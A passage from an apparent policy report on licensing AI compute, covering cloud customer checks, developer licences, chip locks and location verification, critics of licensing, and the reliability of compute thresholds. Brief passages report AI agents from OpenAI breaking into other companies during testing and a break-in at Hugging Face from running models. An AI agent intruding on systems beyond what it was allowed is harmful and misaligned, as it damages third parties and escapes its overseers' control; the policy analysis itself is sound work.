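Chip-hours, like clock cycles, are only a rough measure, and they do not distinguish training from answering users' questions. A popular chatbot could use 69 million chip-hours without training anything. The provider would have to ask the customer whether it was training a model, or look for signs of training such as heavy traffic between chips. A developer could also split its work among four providers and use about 17 million chip-hours at each, so the authority would need a shared register that gave each customer a single identity.

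The authority could issue permits that last 30 days, with the cloud provider withdrawing access to large clusters unless a new permit arrives. The provider's ordinary account controls would then stop the run by default, as a digital licence would. The provider could also move the customer to a smaller cluster or give it time to save its work. Customers who rent from honest providers therefore hardly need a lock on the chip, but a developer that owns its machines, as Google and Meta do, would be checking its own permit.

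The November rule uses a version of these checks, but also makes the chip supplier responsible for them. Holland & Knight explain that a supplier must find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them directly or indirectly. The supplier must also consider whom those customers serve, because the rule covers a firm from an unrestricted country that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company.

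The law firms disagree somewhat about what happens if the data centre will not answer. Holland & Knight and WilmerHale write that the supplier is then presumed to know of a violation. The National Law Review article on remote access describes a refusal as a warning sign that the supplier must resolve before going ahead. In either case, the data centre risks losing its next delivery of chips. That is a serious penalty for a business that must replace its hardware every few years, but it would do little to stop a training run that ends next month.

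BIS has attached similar conditions to sales to China itself. A 2026 rule in the Federal Register caps shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the volume sold to customers for use in the United States, and requires the recipient to screen its remote users. Legal licensing allows several checks that no proposed chip lock can perform, such as comparing sales in two countries.

Rules for foreign data centres do not cover machines in the United States. In January 2024 BIS proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those training large AI models that could assist malicious cyber activity. It did not propose requiring anyone to get permission for a training run because of its size. All these checks mainly concern who the customer is, so an American company training a far more dangerous model would pass them easily.

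### Licensing developers

A licence for developers would cover that American company. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a framework under which an independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. The body could audit applicants, and licence holders would have to test their models before release and report harmful incidents.

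Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues discussed licensing more cautiously in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They wanted safety standards, registration and reporting for the most capable models, and ways to make developers comply. One way was to require a licence to deploy such a model, and possibly to train one.

This kind of licence has an advantage over licensing chips or cloud accounts because it still applies when the developer moves to different machines. It can also depend on factors other than the amount of compute, such as how well the company protects its models from theft and whether it acted on earlier test results. A regulator that already knows the company can judge its next application faster than one that first encounters it halfway through a training run. The drawbacks are that the regulator must understand the developer's work well enough to judge it, and that a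 developer training in secret will not apply for a licence.

Legislators have mostly required reporting instead of licences. Neither the European Union's AI Act nor California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires developers to get permission before training a model. The EU act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold or of learning that it will. The California act applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report critical safety incidents, and the largest must also publish their safety frameworks.

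China's rules come closer to a licence. Since August 2023, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. These requirements apply to public services regardless of how much compute went into them, so a company could train a very large model for internal use without meeting either one.

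None of these governments has tried licensing developers for large training runs, so this record does not show that licensing would fail. It does suggest that a compute threshold is much easier to pass into law than a power to refuse licences. A notification law could still help a government prepare for licensing, because the government would learn who the largest developers are and its officials would get some practice in assessing them.

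### Digital licences against smuggling

Smugglers do not apply for licences, so a legal licence does not bind them. Grunewald and Fist estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (CNAS, 2025) that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. At the usual 40 per cent of peak speed, 140,000 H100s in one cluster could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about three weeks, though smuggled chips are more likely to be scattered among many buyers.

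That range is wide because people outside the trade know so little about it. Prosecutions give firmer but much smaller numbers. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, or about 5,000 chips at roughly $31,000 each. Even the low estimate for 2024 is twice that, and one case is not enough to tell whether the median estimate is right.

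The limited argument for digital licences is that they would make smuggling unprofitable, which was the purpose of Petrie's firmware design. The issuer could automatically renew the licence of every chip that was not missing, and would not need to know what a chip was computing or how many others were working with it.

Such a licence can last much longer than one meant to interrupt a training run. Suppose a chip works for five years and a smuggler takes it on the day its owner loads a 90-day licence. The buyer gets at most 90 days of use, or about 5 per cent of the chip's life, so few people would pay the full price for it. Over five years, a chip would need about 20 renewals. In the firmware design, where each new licence blows a fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses would have 80 left for restarts, enough for one about every 23 days. The design therefore copes fairly comfortably with 90-day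 licences, though it looked strained with weekly ones.

The lock would not prevent renting. If a Chinese company rents chips in a Malaysian data centre, the chips are where their lawful owner says they are, so the issuer would have no reason to withhold the next licence. Customer checks would have to deal with that case. The lock also would not stop an owner from misreporting a sale, unless the issuer could confirm where the chip was.

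Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties supported a version in the House of Representatives. As introduced, the bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported advanced chips, and obliged exporters to report chips that had gone to the wrong place or user. It also called for a study of further security mechanisms.

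A trusted server can verify a chip's location by timing its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. A slow reply proves very little, because the network may be congested. The chip also has to sign its reply with a key that nobody can copy, or a smuggler could leave a small device in Malaysia to answer for it.

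Location verification is weaker than an expiring licence, because a chip that reports from the wrong country keeps working. But it gives BIS a reason to refuse the exporter or buyer its next licence, and it does not give anyone the power to turn off chips in lawful use.

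## The case against licensing access to compute

Opponents of compute licensing object to requiring permission, whether an official or a chip checks for it. They expect licences to protect the leading AI companies and to give a few governments power over everyone else's computing. Many would regulate harmful uses of AI instead. Much of the argument dates from the summer of 2023, soon after Sam Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency, and mostly concerned licences for developers. It also applies to licences for chips and cloud accounts, though not always as strongly.

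### Newcomers and established companies

Applying for a licence takes lawyers, safety tests and security staff, and a small applicant may need nearly as many as a large one. An opinion piece in Reason (2023) argues that licensing therefore favours large companies, which can also influence the requirements to keep rivals out. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, suggest that this had already begun, because the lobbying for licences can itself be seen as regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

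They also think concentration makes AI less safe. If thousands of applications run on one company's model, a flaw in that model exposes all of them. If every employer screens applicants with the same model, it may reject the same person everywhere. They would rather have academics, companies and nonprofits all building and testing the best models.

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argues that the greater danger is the licensing board's discretion. Howard, a machine-learning researcher, wrote it as a critique of *Frontier AI Regulation*, in which Anderljung and colleagues discussed licensing developers. He points out that a newcomer would need permission just to match the state of the art, and that the board granting it might become the most powerful group in the world. Open models would fare worst because their developers can never promise the board that people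 will use them safely. Anyone who downloads an open model can retrain it for another purpose.

The usual reply is that small computations would need no licence. Falcon, an example from Narayanan and Kapoor, was one of the most capable open models of mid-2023. Its training took 384 A100 chips and 60 days, and they estimate that it cost less than $1 million. At 40 per cent of the A100's peak 16-bit speed, that is about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, a fortieth of a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Falcon's developers would have needed no licence under most of the proposals, but they would have needed approval under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which starts at 10²² FLOP.

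The exemption helps much less if a company wants to catch up with the leaders. Suppose the threshold stays at 10²⁶ FLOP and the largest training runs start there and grow fourfold a year, roughly their recent rate. After two years the leaders are using 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and a company that stays below the threshold is using less than a sixteenth of that. The authority could raise the threshold every year, but people who want to slow frontier AI would rather lower it as algorithms improve.

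For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the wait for a licence is probably a bigger obstacle than the application fee. Such a run takes about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost some $140 million at an illustrative $2 an hour. An application costing $5 million would add less than 4 per cent. But if a newcomer had rented 10,000 chips and the decision took 90 days, the idle chips would cost $43 million. An established company could use its chips to serve customers during those 90 days.

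Expiry adds the risk that the authority will stop the run before it finishes. On 10,000 chips it would last about 290 days, so a developer with 90-day licences would need three renewals. Even if the authority had a 95 per cent chance of granting each one, there would be a one-in-seven chance that it refused one of them. An investor choosing between a newcomer and a company with other income would take this risk into account. The authority could issue a licence for the whole run, but then it could not use the expiry date to stop the run partway through.

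The exemption also does not remove the cost of the hardware, because a university with an exempt cluster would still pay for secure processors if every new AI chip contained one. Petrie and Aarne's rough estimates of the computing power needed to encrypt an H100's traffic add up to 14 per cent of the chip's total. That share of 1,000 chips at $30,000 each is worth about $4.2 million. A simple firmware licence would cost much less, but it would not exempt small clusters.

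These sums only illustrate the argument. Neither Howard nor Narayanan and Kapoor estimate what a licence would cost or how many companies it would keep out. Their claim about incumbents is plausible because it follows from how approval systems work, and supporters of licensing have not really answered it for companies near the frontier. Published criteria and a deadline for decisions would help, but not for an open-model developer if the criteria required control over how people use the model.

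Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that governments could not enforce a licensing rule, which seems to conflict with the claim that it would shut out competitors. The two claims can both be true if honest companies obey and others don't. They expect licensing to cause a delay of a few years at most, because training keeps getting cheaper. They cite the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard, which fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. At that rate, a $140 million run would cost $14 million after a little over four years. Some supporters of a slowdown would still consider a delay of a few years worthwhile.

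### Off-switches and the H20 dispute

Attackers or foreign governments might use a lock built into a chip, an objection that does not apply to a paper licence. Nvidia raised this objection in August 2025, when the American and Chinese governments were both taking an interest in controls on its chips. Earlier that year, Democratic congressman Bill Foster had told Reuters about a planned bill that would have directed regulators to track exported chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up.

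The Chinese government was concerned about the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, Chinese regulators summoned the company's executives over possible "tracking and positioning" functions. The following week Nvidia published a denial in English and Chinese. David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official, wrote the denial, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

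In Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber denies that the company's chips contain any of these and asks American policymakers not to require them. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch lets somebody disable it remotely. Reber argues that either would create a single point of failure and be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. He considers remotely wiping a lost phone different because the feature is optional and the owner controls it.

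His historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It encrypted communications but gave the government a way to read them. Researchers found flaws that could let people tamper with the system, and buyers distrusted it simply because the government had access.

Nvidia had a commercial reason to reassure Chinese customers. Reber's examples also fit an expiring licence poorly. A licence check needs no access to the owner's data, unlike the Clipper Chip, which gave the government access to private messages. A licensing scheme could also be public, and a chip that stops when its allowance runs out does not have to accept a remote "off" command. Reber lists CT scanners, traffic systems and casino machines among the products that contain Nvidia's processors, but Petrie and colleagues would add their mechanism only to powerful AI chips in data centres.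 The supercomputers on his list would probably still be affected.

His objection about a single point of failure is stronger. An attacker who cut off the issuer for longer than the current licences lasted would stop every chip that depended on it. Someone who stole the issuer's key could only grant licences, which would keep chips running. Someone who stole the manufacturer's firmware key could do worse, but that is a risk wherever chips accept signed updates.

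Petrie and colleagues propose an open design to address the fear of spying. Nothing would leave the chip without the owner's permission and review, and the owner could compile the firmware from public source code. They accept that a secure processor with extensive access to the AI chip gives attackers another target, so they want it to be as simple as possible and thoroughly tested. They also expect some security gains, because the enclosure would block several physical attacks that work on current chips, and encryption would make it harder for employees to steal models.

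This should reassure a buyer who fears a hidden function, but not one who fears the published function, since the same design could block a chip that had missed its updates. The proposed remedy is to let any owner return permanently to basic rules that restrict only cluster size. A hospital could safely rely on that option, but a foreign company with a large cluster could not.

### What has happened since Nvidia's statement

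Nvidia has taken some steps towards tracking its chips, but not towards disabling them. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the company introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool for customers to monitor their chips, and confirmed that the tool could show which country the chips were in. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, still opposed the location checks in the Chip Security Act, calling them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

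Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, says, however, that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that chip tracking is feasible. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he described their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

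On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud providers to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Congress was then investigating how Nvidia's chips had reached China. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that the US Commerce Department will be able to audit the results. Reber found phone tracking acceptable because users could choose whether to use it, but these cloud providers no longer have that choice. Nvidia has still not accepted a switch that turns chips off.

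Congress may soon discuss requiring licences to operate advanced chips. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Senate's defence bill includes the Chip Security Act, which would provide for locating chips but not disabling them. Infobae adds that Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027, under which every advanced chip would have to verify an operating licence before going online.

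It is hard to tell whether such a lock would drive buyers to other suppliers, because other restrictions have affected the same market. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reports that Nvidia had sold none of these chips to China two months after President Trump allowed the sales. By August 2026 the company's revenue from Chinese data centres was near zero, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Distrust of American chips could be part of the reason, but so could export controls or pressure from the Chinese government, and the effects cannot be separated using these figures.

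The clearest sign of buyers moving elsewhere also comes from export controls. *U.S. Tightens Grip on AI Chips* reports that after new American limits in 2025, Huawei sped up production of its own AI chips, including one reportedly equivalent to the H100, while AMD expected to lose $800 million. An expiring licence might drive away fewer customers than a ban, since it would let them keep buying, but every purchase would carry the risk of a later shutdown.

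Estimates of the cost of other rules are similarly loose. Chris McGuire, a former US security official, said in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* that the November 2026 export rule would affect hundreds of billions of dollars in capital flows. That is an opinion about a much broader rule, and redirected money is not necessarily lost. Infobae cites a September finding by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, that having chips signal their location was the cheapest of the options in the Chip Security Act. This finding does not apply to licences, because a system that also stopped chips from running would need more support staff and better protection against mistakes.

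### Regulating uses instead of compute

Howard opposes any licensing of training. He argues that a model is a mathematical function that turns some numbers into others, and that it cannot hurt anyone until somebody uses it. The law punishes the person who does harm with a computer or paper, and does not require the maker to ensure that customers never misuse it. He would therefore regulate high-risk applications, such as those in medicine, and require companies to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. Some connections would need a safety check first.

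He would also have governments secure the tools an attacker might use, such as benchtop DNA printers if they could produce a dangerous pathogen. That would be a big job, he admits, but smaller and less intrusive than restricting the world's computers. Advanced AI could help find such weak points. These measures would also work against small models and foreign developers, which a compute licence might never reach.

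Howard's claim that development by itself is harmless has become harder to defend. OpenAI was still testing its agents when they broke into other companies in July 2026. One could call the test a use of the model, but a law on uses would then have to cover what developers do in their own laboratories before release, and it would begin to resemble the oversight that Howard opposes.

Liability also works less well when the damage is very large. A company worth $1 billion that caused $100 billion in harm could pay for at most 1 per cent of it, so the threat of a lawsuit would not make it careful enough. Insurance might cover some of the shortfall, but it would not help with the irreversible harms that worry Petrie and colleagues.

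Howard thought there was time to learn before acting. He cited two forecasters who put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1 per cent. Few people at the leading AI companies would accept that figure now, judging by the number who signed the July 2026 letter asking for ways to slow development. His advice on DNA printers and infrastructure is sound even if he was wrong about the timing, and governments could follow it whether or not they license compute.

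Licensing is also not the only way to prevent irreversible harm. Carpenter (2024) examines whether governments could approve frontier models the way the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, after required experiments. He finds that a simple version would fit badly for several reasons, including that the product is hard to define and the possible harms are too uncertain for anyone to give them reliable probabilities. A compute licence partly avoids the definition problem, because an official can count operations without deciding what a model is. But if the official has to approve a training run before it starts, there is no finished model to test, and the official has even less evidence than a medicines regulator would.

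The choice between licensing compute and regulating its use depends on whether defences can keep up with the most capable models. If they can, licensing has little benefit to justify its drawbacks. But if one undefended weakness could cause a catastrophe, rules on use would come too late. Howard offers no evidence that society would find and secure every such weakness in time, and supporters of licensing cannot show that it wouldn't.

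### Countries without their own chips

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, applies the argument about concentration to countries. Gomes cites a survey that found GPUs in the public cloud data centres of only 30 countries. The United States and China together had 49 cloud regions with GPUs, and the rest of the world had 52. By another estimate, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15 per cent.

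Most countries therefore cannot train a frontier model whether or not anyone requires a licence. They can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and adapt it on ordinary servers. If access to such models were restricted, Gomes expects people to use unapproved tools, depend more on foreign cloud companies, or turn to providers outside Western rules. Regulators would then see less of what was happening and the risk might not fall, which is the paradox in his title.

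His evidence for this shift is suggestive at best. He cites chip smuggling, which does show that buyers evade restrictions, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. But office workers' use of banned chatbots is poor evidence of how developers who need thousands of chips would behave. A training licence also would not remove models that people have already downloaded. It would affect poorer countries mainly by reducing the supply of new open models, if the authority refused to license the developers of those models or required them to keep the weights secret.

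The concentration of computing power can also be an argument for licensing, because a licence is easier to enforce when two governments could together regulate about 90 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance. The same concentration makes the licence's effects harder for everyone else to escape. Gomes argues that cheaper AI will not end other countries' dependence on foreign providers. The price of using a model as capable as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in two years, but a country that buys the service from abroad still cannot train a model for its own language or institutions, and its data still goes to a foreign provider.

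Despite this, Gomes supports controls on chips. He thinks governments should let models circulate and govern the hardware that runs them, and he proposes three initial rules:

- Chips would keep a signed record of training runs above a threshold set well below the frontier.
- The most capable models would run only on verified installations, so that nobody could copy them without permission.
- Chips would report at regular intervals that they were complying, and those that missed a report would lose some capability but would not shut down immediately.

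He also accepts chips that can check their licences offline and that slow down or shut off when those licences expire. He acknowledges that this could deter buyers, citing the researcher Lennart Heim's warning that even allied countries might avoid chips with a remote off-switch. To prevent abuse, he would not let any government, company or regulator slow a chip or revoke its licence alone. Independent auditors could check a log of every such decision, the rules would lapse unless renewed, and civil society groups would have a formal role in oversight. He would also have regional authorities, under bodies such as the African Union or Mercosur, verify compliance so that poorer countries help run the system. He suggests public funding for trials but does not estimate the cost.

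Gomes's claim that his rules would not restrict what anyone may build or train is true only if chips keep working whenever their owners report honestly. Renewal would then depend on the owner's reporting record rather than an official's opinion of the project. This would remove much of the discretion that Howard fears and let a newcomer grow past the threshold without asking permission. However, the authority could not stop a dangerous run that the developer had reported correctly.

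## Does the size of a computation identify the dangerous work?

Licensing by size makes sense only if the large computations are the dangerous ones. The EU act relies on this assumption to a limited extent with its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, as did the revoked American executive order with its threshold of 10²⁶. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, points out that neither government justified its threshold. Neither rule requires developers to get permission to train, so a badly placed threshold mostly causes extra work. Under a licensing rule, the same mistake could stop a harmless run or let a dangerous one through.

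### Filters and permits

Heim and Koessler give the fullest defence of thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that as training compute rises, a model's loss (a measure of its prediction errors) falls in a fairly regular way. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm through misuse or through goals that nobody intended. None of these relationships is exact, so they call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk.

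Supporters of a compute threshold defend it mainly on practical grounds, such as that compute is easy to estimate before a run begins. With a given algorithm, developers who evade the rule by using less compute will also generally get a weaker model. A capability test may be a better guide to risk, but it can only be run once there is a model to test.

Heim and Koessler would therefore use compute as an "initial filter" to select models for a closer look. Because compute is a crude measure, it should trigger light requirements, such as notification, and more precise measures should determine when more burdensome ones apply. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) says more bluntly that compute thresholds should not "define conditions under which a risky activity may go ahead."

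That objection applies fully to a ban above a fixed size, but less to a licensing office that examines each application, because size then determines only who has to apply. Applicants still face delay and possible refusal, so a licensing threshold needs to be more accurate than a reporting one. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues that requiring registration has little downside, whereas restricting deployment calls for careful cost-benefit analysis. It adds that compute and cost may be the only workable measures until governments can evaluate models well.

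Hooker, a computer scientist who led the research lab Cohere For AI, doubts that the size of a computation works even as a filter. She reports that the best scores of small models on a public leaderboard rose from an average of about 39 per cent to 77 per cent in two years. Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. These comparisons are weak evidence because they measure size in parameters, and a small model trained on a lot of data can use as much compute as a large one.

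Her biological example is better. The executive order set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. One such model, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded it sixfold but did not clearly pose more risk than earlier ones. A FLOP count also does not distinguish models that have had safety training from those that haven't. Models that serve many languages are more likely to cross a compute threshold, because each added language takes more compute.

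Part of this disagreement is about which harms matter. Hooker is concerned with models already in use, nearly all of which were below the thresholds when she wrote, while Heim and Koessler are concerned with new, large-scale dangers. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that such dangers will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute, because these have consistently been the best language models. This argument is the more relevant one for people who want a way to slow frontier AI. But it concerns the first developer to reach a dangerous capability, and later developers may reach it with much less compute.

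### How fast a threshold erodes

If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of r each year, it falls tenfold in 1 ÷ log₁₀(r) years. The table applies this to a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 16-fold | 0.8 | 1.7 |
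| 60-fold | 0.6 | 1.1 |

The threefold rate comes from Ho and colleagues, who studied data from 2012 to 2023 and concentrated on pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects two other estimates of three- or fourfold, one of them a guess by Dario Amodei. The two highest rates come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the later stages of training. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted the agreement to ban large training runs. The sixfold rate is only a middle value for illustration.

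All of these rates are shaky. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, finds that the compute needed falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more, but calls existing estimates "incredibly uncertain". Relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change an estimate by nearly a factor of ten. The paper also suggests that most of the improvement may come from better data rather than better algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models directly and estimates yearly reductions ranging from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, but describes its method as quite unreliable.

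The low and high figures may also measure different things. MIRI's "catch-up" rate is how quickly the computation needed to match an existing capability falls. Followers know that the goal is possible and can often copy published methods, so this rate should be high. It is also the rate that matters most for a threshold meant to contain a known danger. MIRI favours a halt and its figure suits that position, though Epoch AI's upper estimates are not far from MIRI's lower ones.

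A developer confined to a small cluster may catch up more slowly than these rates imply. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. One was the move from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, on which today's language models are based. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help more in larger training runs. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of the same work, puts the combined gain from most of the other innovations tested at less than tenfold.

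Even the slow rate is a problem for a licence that exempts small clusters. An exempt cluster of 1,000 chips needs about 290 days for 10²⁵ FLOP. At the threefold rate, it could begin to reproduce today's 10²⁶ FLOP capability in about two years, or in ten months at the 16-fold rate. Finished models also spread quickly. *Epoch AI's Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier. Developers may have trained those models on large clusters, so this is evidence of how fast capabilities spread rather than how cheaply they can be created.

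Heim and Koessler answer that efficiency rises gradually and through ordinary progress, not evasion. That doesn't help a regulator who fears the capability itself. They give a better reply elsewhere, where they list society's ability to cope with failures and attacks among the factors that should influence the threshold. If two years is long enough to fix the software that a model could attack, the regulator can let the compute needed for that capability fall below the threshold. But if no defence is possible, the threshold has to fall as fast as the compute requirement.

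### Gains outside the main training run

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. Developers usually do this after pre-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most language models once used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for everything afterwards. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make the later stage much more productive. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, developers could then get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute.

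Epoch AI compares two hypothetical models that each cost $2 million to improve after pre-training. Pre-training costs $200 million for the first and $20 million for the second. With the new methods, the second could perform as well as the first for about a ninth of the total cost. Epoch AI thinks this is why OpenAI could release GPT-5 in August 2025 with probably less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, and still do better on many useful tasks. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training if OpenAI had kept to its earlier pattern. Aguirre's proposed cap is the same size, so a regulator watching for the next big jump in compute would have missed GPT-5's gains in capability.

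Compute still matters, however. Epoch AI estimated that compute for the later stage could grow tenfold every four months, which would soon make it a large part of the budget. It therefore expected that pace to last little more than a year, and GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. On this account, GPT-5 was a temporary exception, but it shows that when a new method arrives, a more capable model can use less training compute than a less capable one.

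It also makes Heim and Koessler's 2024 advice to count only pre-training outdated. They gave that advice partly because fine-tuning usually added around 1 per cent, but a rule written that way would now omit a growing share of the work. The preamble to the EU act suggests including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, and a count kept by the chips would include reinforcement learning automatically.

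A model can also perform better after training if its operator uses more compute for each answer. The model can write out a longer chain of reasoning, or make many attempts and keep the best. Suppose a model solves a certain problem 5 per cent of the time and a program can check the answer. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 99.4 per cent. Without a reliable check, the operator would not know which attempt to keep.

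*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that extra compute at run time could make training thresholds unworkable, because a model below the threshold could perform like one above it. But a model as capable as GPT-4 might not make good use of 100,000 times its normal compute, since performance tends to level off until researchers find ways around the plateau. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) adds that the gains depend heavily on the model and the difficulty of the task, so nobody has a formula for converting run-time compute into an equivalent amount of training.

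The amounts are small compared with a training threshold. A model that performs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token (a word or part of a word) uses 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for an answer of 1,000 tokens. An answer that used ten thousand times as much computation would take 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which an eight-chip server at 40 per cent of peak speed could perform in about ten minutes. The operator would have to produce 50 million answers of this larger kind to reach a total of 10²⁶ FLOP.

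### Distant sites and separate modules

Developers increasingly train one model at several sites. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes OpenAI's chief system architect as saying that the company had to use several clusters for that model because no single one was big enough. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a more scattered example, INTELLECT-2, which the Prime Intellect team trained through "globally decentralized reinforcement learning". Reinforcement learning suits this arrangement because much of the work is running the model on separate tasks, which the sites can do without constant communication.

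Splitting a training run across several sites doesn't weaken the link between size and danger, because a run of 10²⁶ FLOP is as large in ten places as in one. But it does make the size harder to see. Unless the company openly declares all its sites, this is a serious problem for a rule that relies on each provider to notice a big customer. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* makes this point about customer checks that apply only above a compute threshold.

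*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) considers several responses, including limiting the total memory of unmonitored clusters, reducing their permitted size, and asking internet providers to look for suspicious transfers between sites. Each makes the scheme more intrusive or harder to run, and Barnett concedes that a competent adversary might defeat the checks on internet traffic.

Modular systems raise a different question, which is what to count. Hooker gives three examples:

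- A "mixture of experts" is one model with several specialised parts, only some of which work on a given input. She would count the training of every part, since the final performance depends on all of them.
- An ensemble combines models that were separate during training. The regulator could count the final model alone or add up all the models that went into it.
- A cascade passes the output of one model to the next. None of the models may be very capable alone, but the whole system might be.

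Suppose a developer trains ten specialist models with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP each and joins them into one system. If the licensing threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, the developer needs no licence when the regulator counts each model separately, but needs one when the regulator adds their compute together, because the total is 2 × 10²⁶. But adding compute together would also cover ordinary products that chain several models, and it overstates the danger if the ten models contribute little to one another.

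Joining finished models takes hardly any compute, so a chip would have no large computation to block when the combined system became dangerous. An authority could require a licence to run that system, but it would then be licensing use instead of training.

### Licensing large-scale use

The harm in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face came from running models, which a licence based on the size of a training run would not cover. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds the same gap in the European, American and British compute thresholds, which do not address inference.

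Licensing all large-scale use of AI chips, one possible remedy, would mostly catch popular services. Suppose the model from the earlier example powers a chatbot that gives a billion answers a day. It would use 2 × 10²³ FLOP a day and reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 50 days, even if every answer were about recipes or homework. Suppose somebody also runs 1,000 hacking agents on the same model for three days, each producing 100 tokens a second. The agents would use about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP in all, or about one-fortieth of what the chatbot uses in a day.

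A limit on speed would not separate them either. The agents need 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, or about 50 chips at 40 per cent of peak speed. In practice they would probably need several times as many, because chips that generate text are idle much of the time while data loads from memory, but that would still be a small cluster. A regulator who set the limit low enough to cover the agents would have to license many hospitals, universities and small companies.

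Licensing services would also affect ordinary users and providers differently from licensing training. A developer can usually resume a stopped training run from a saved copy, but a service stops working for its customers as soon as its licence lapses. To judge whether a service was harmful, the authority would need to know what people were using it for, and Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring a training run. Providers would also have to check identities for huge numbers of small, often automated requests, whereas today's proposals mostly deal with a few large customers.

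Much of the technology for supervising use already exists. Ansari examines 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and finds that 15 have a technical basis in commercial products. This finding assumes a cooperative company and users with modest skills. He rates none of the 20 as adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards built into a model.

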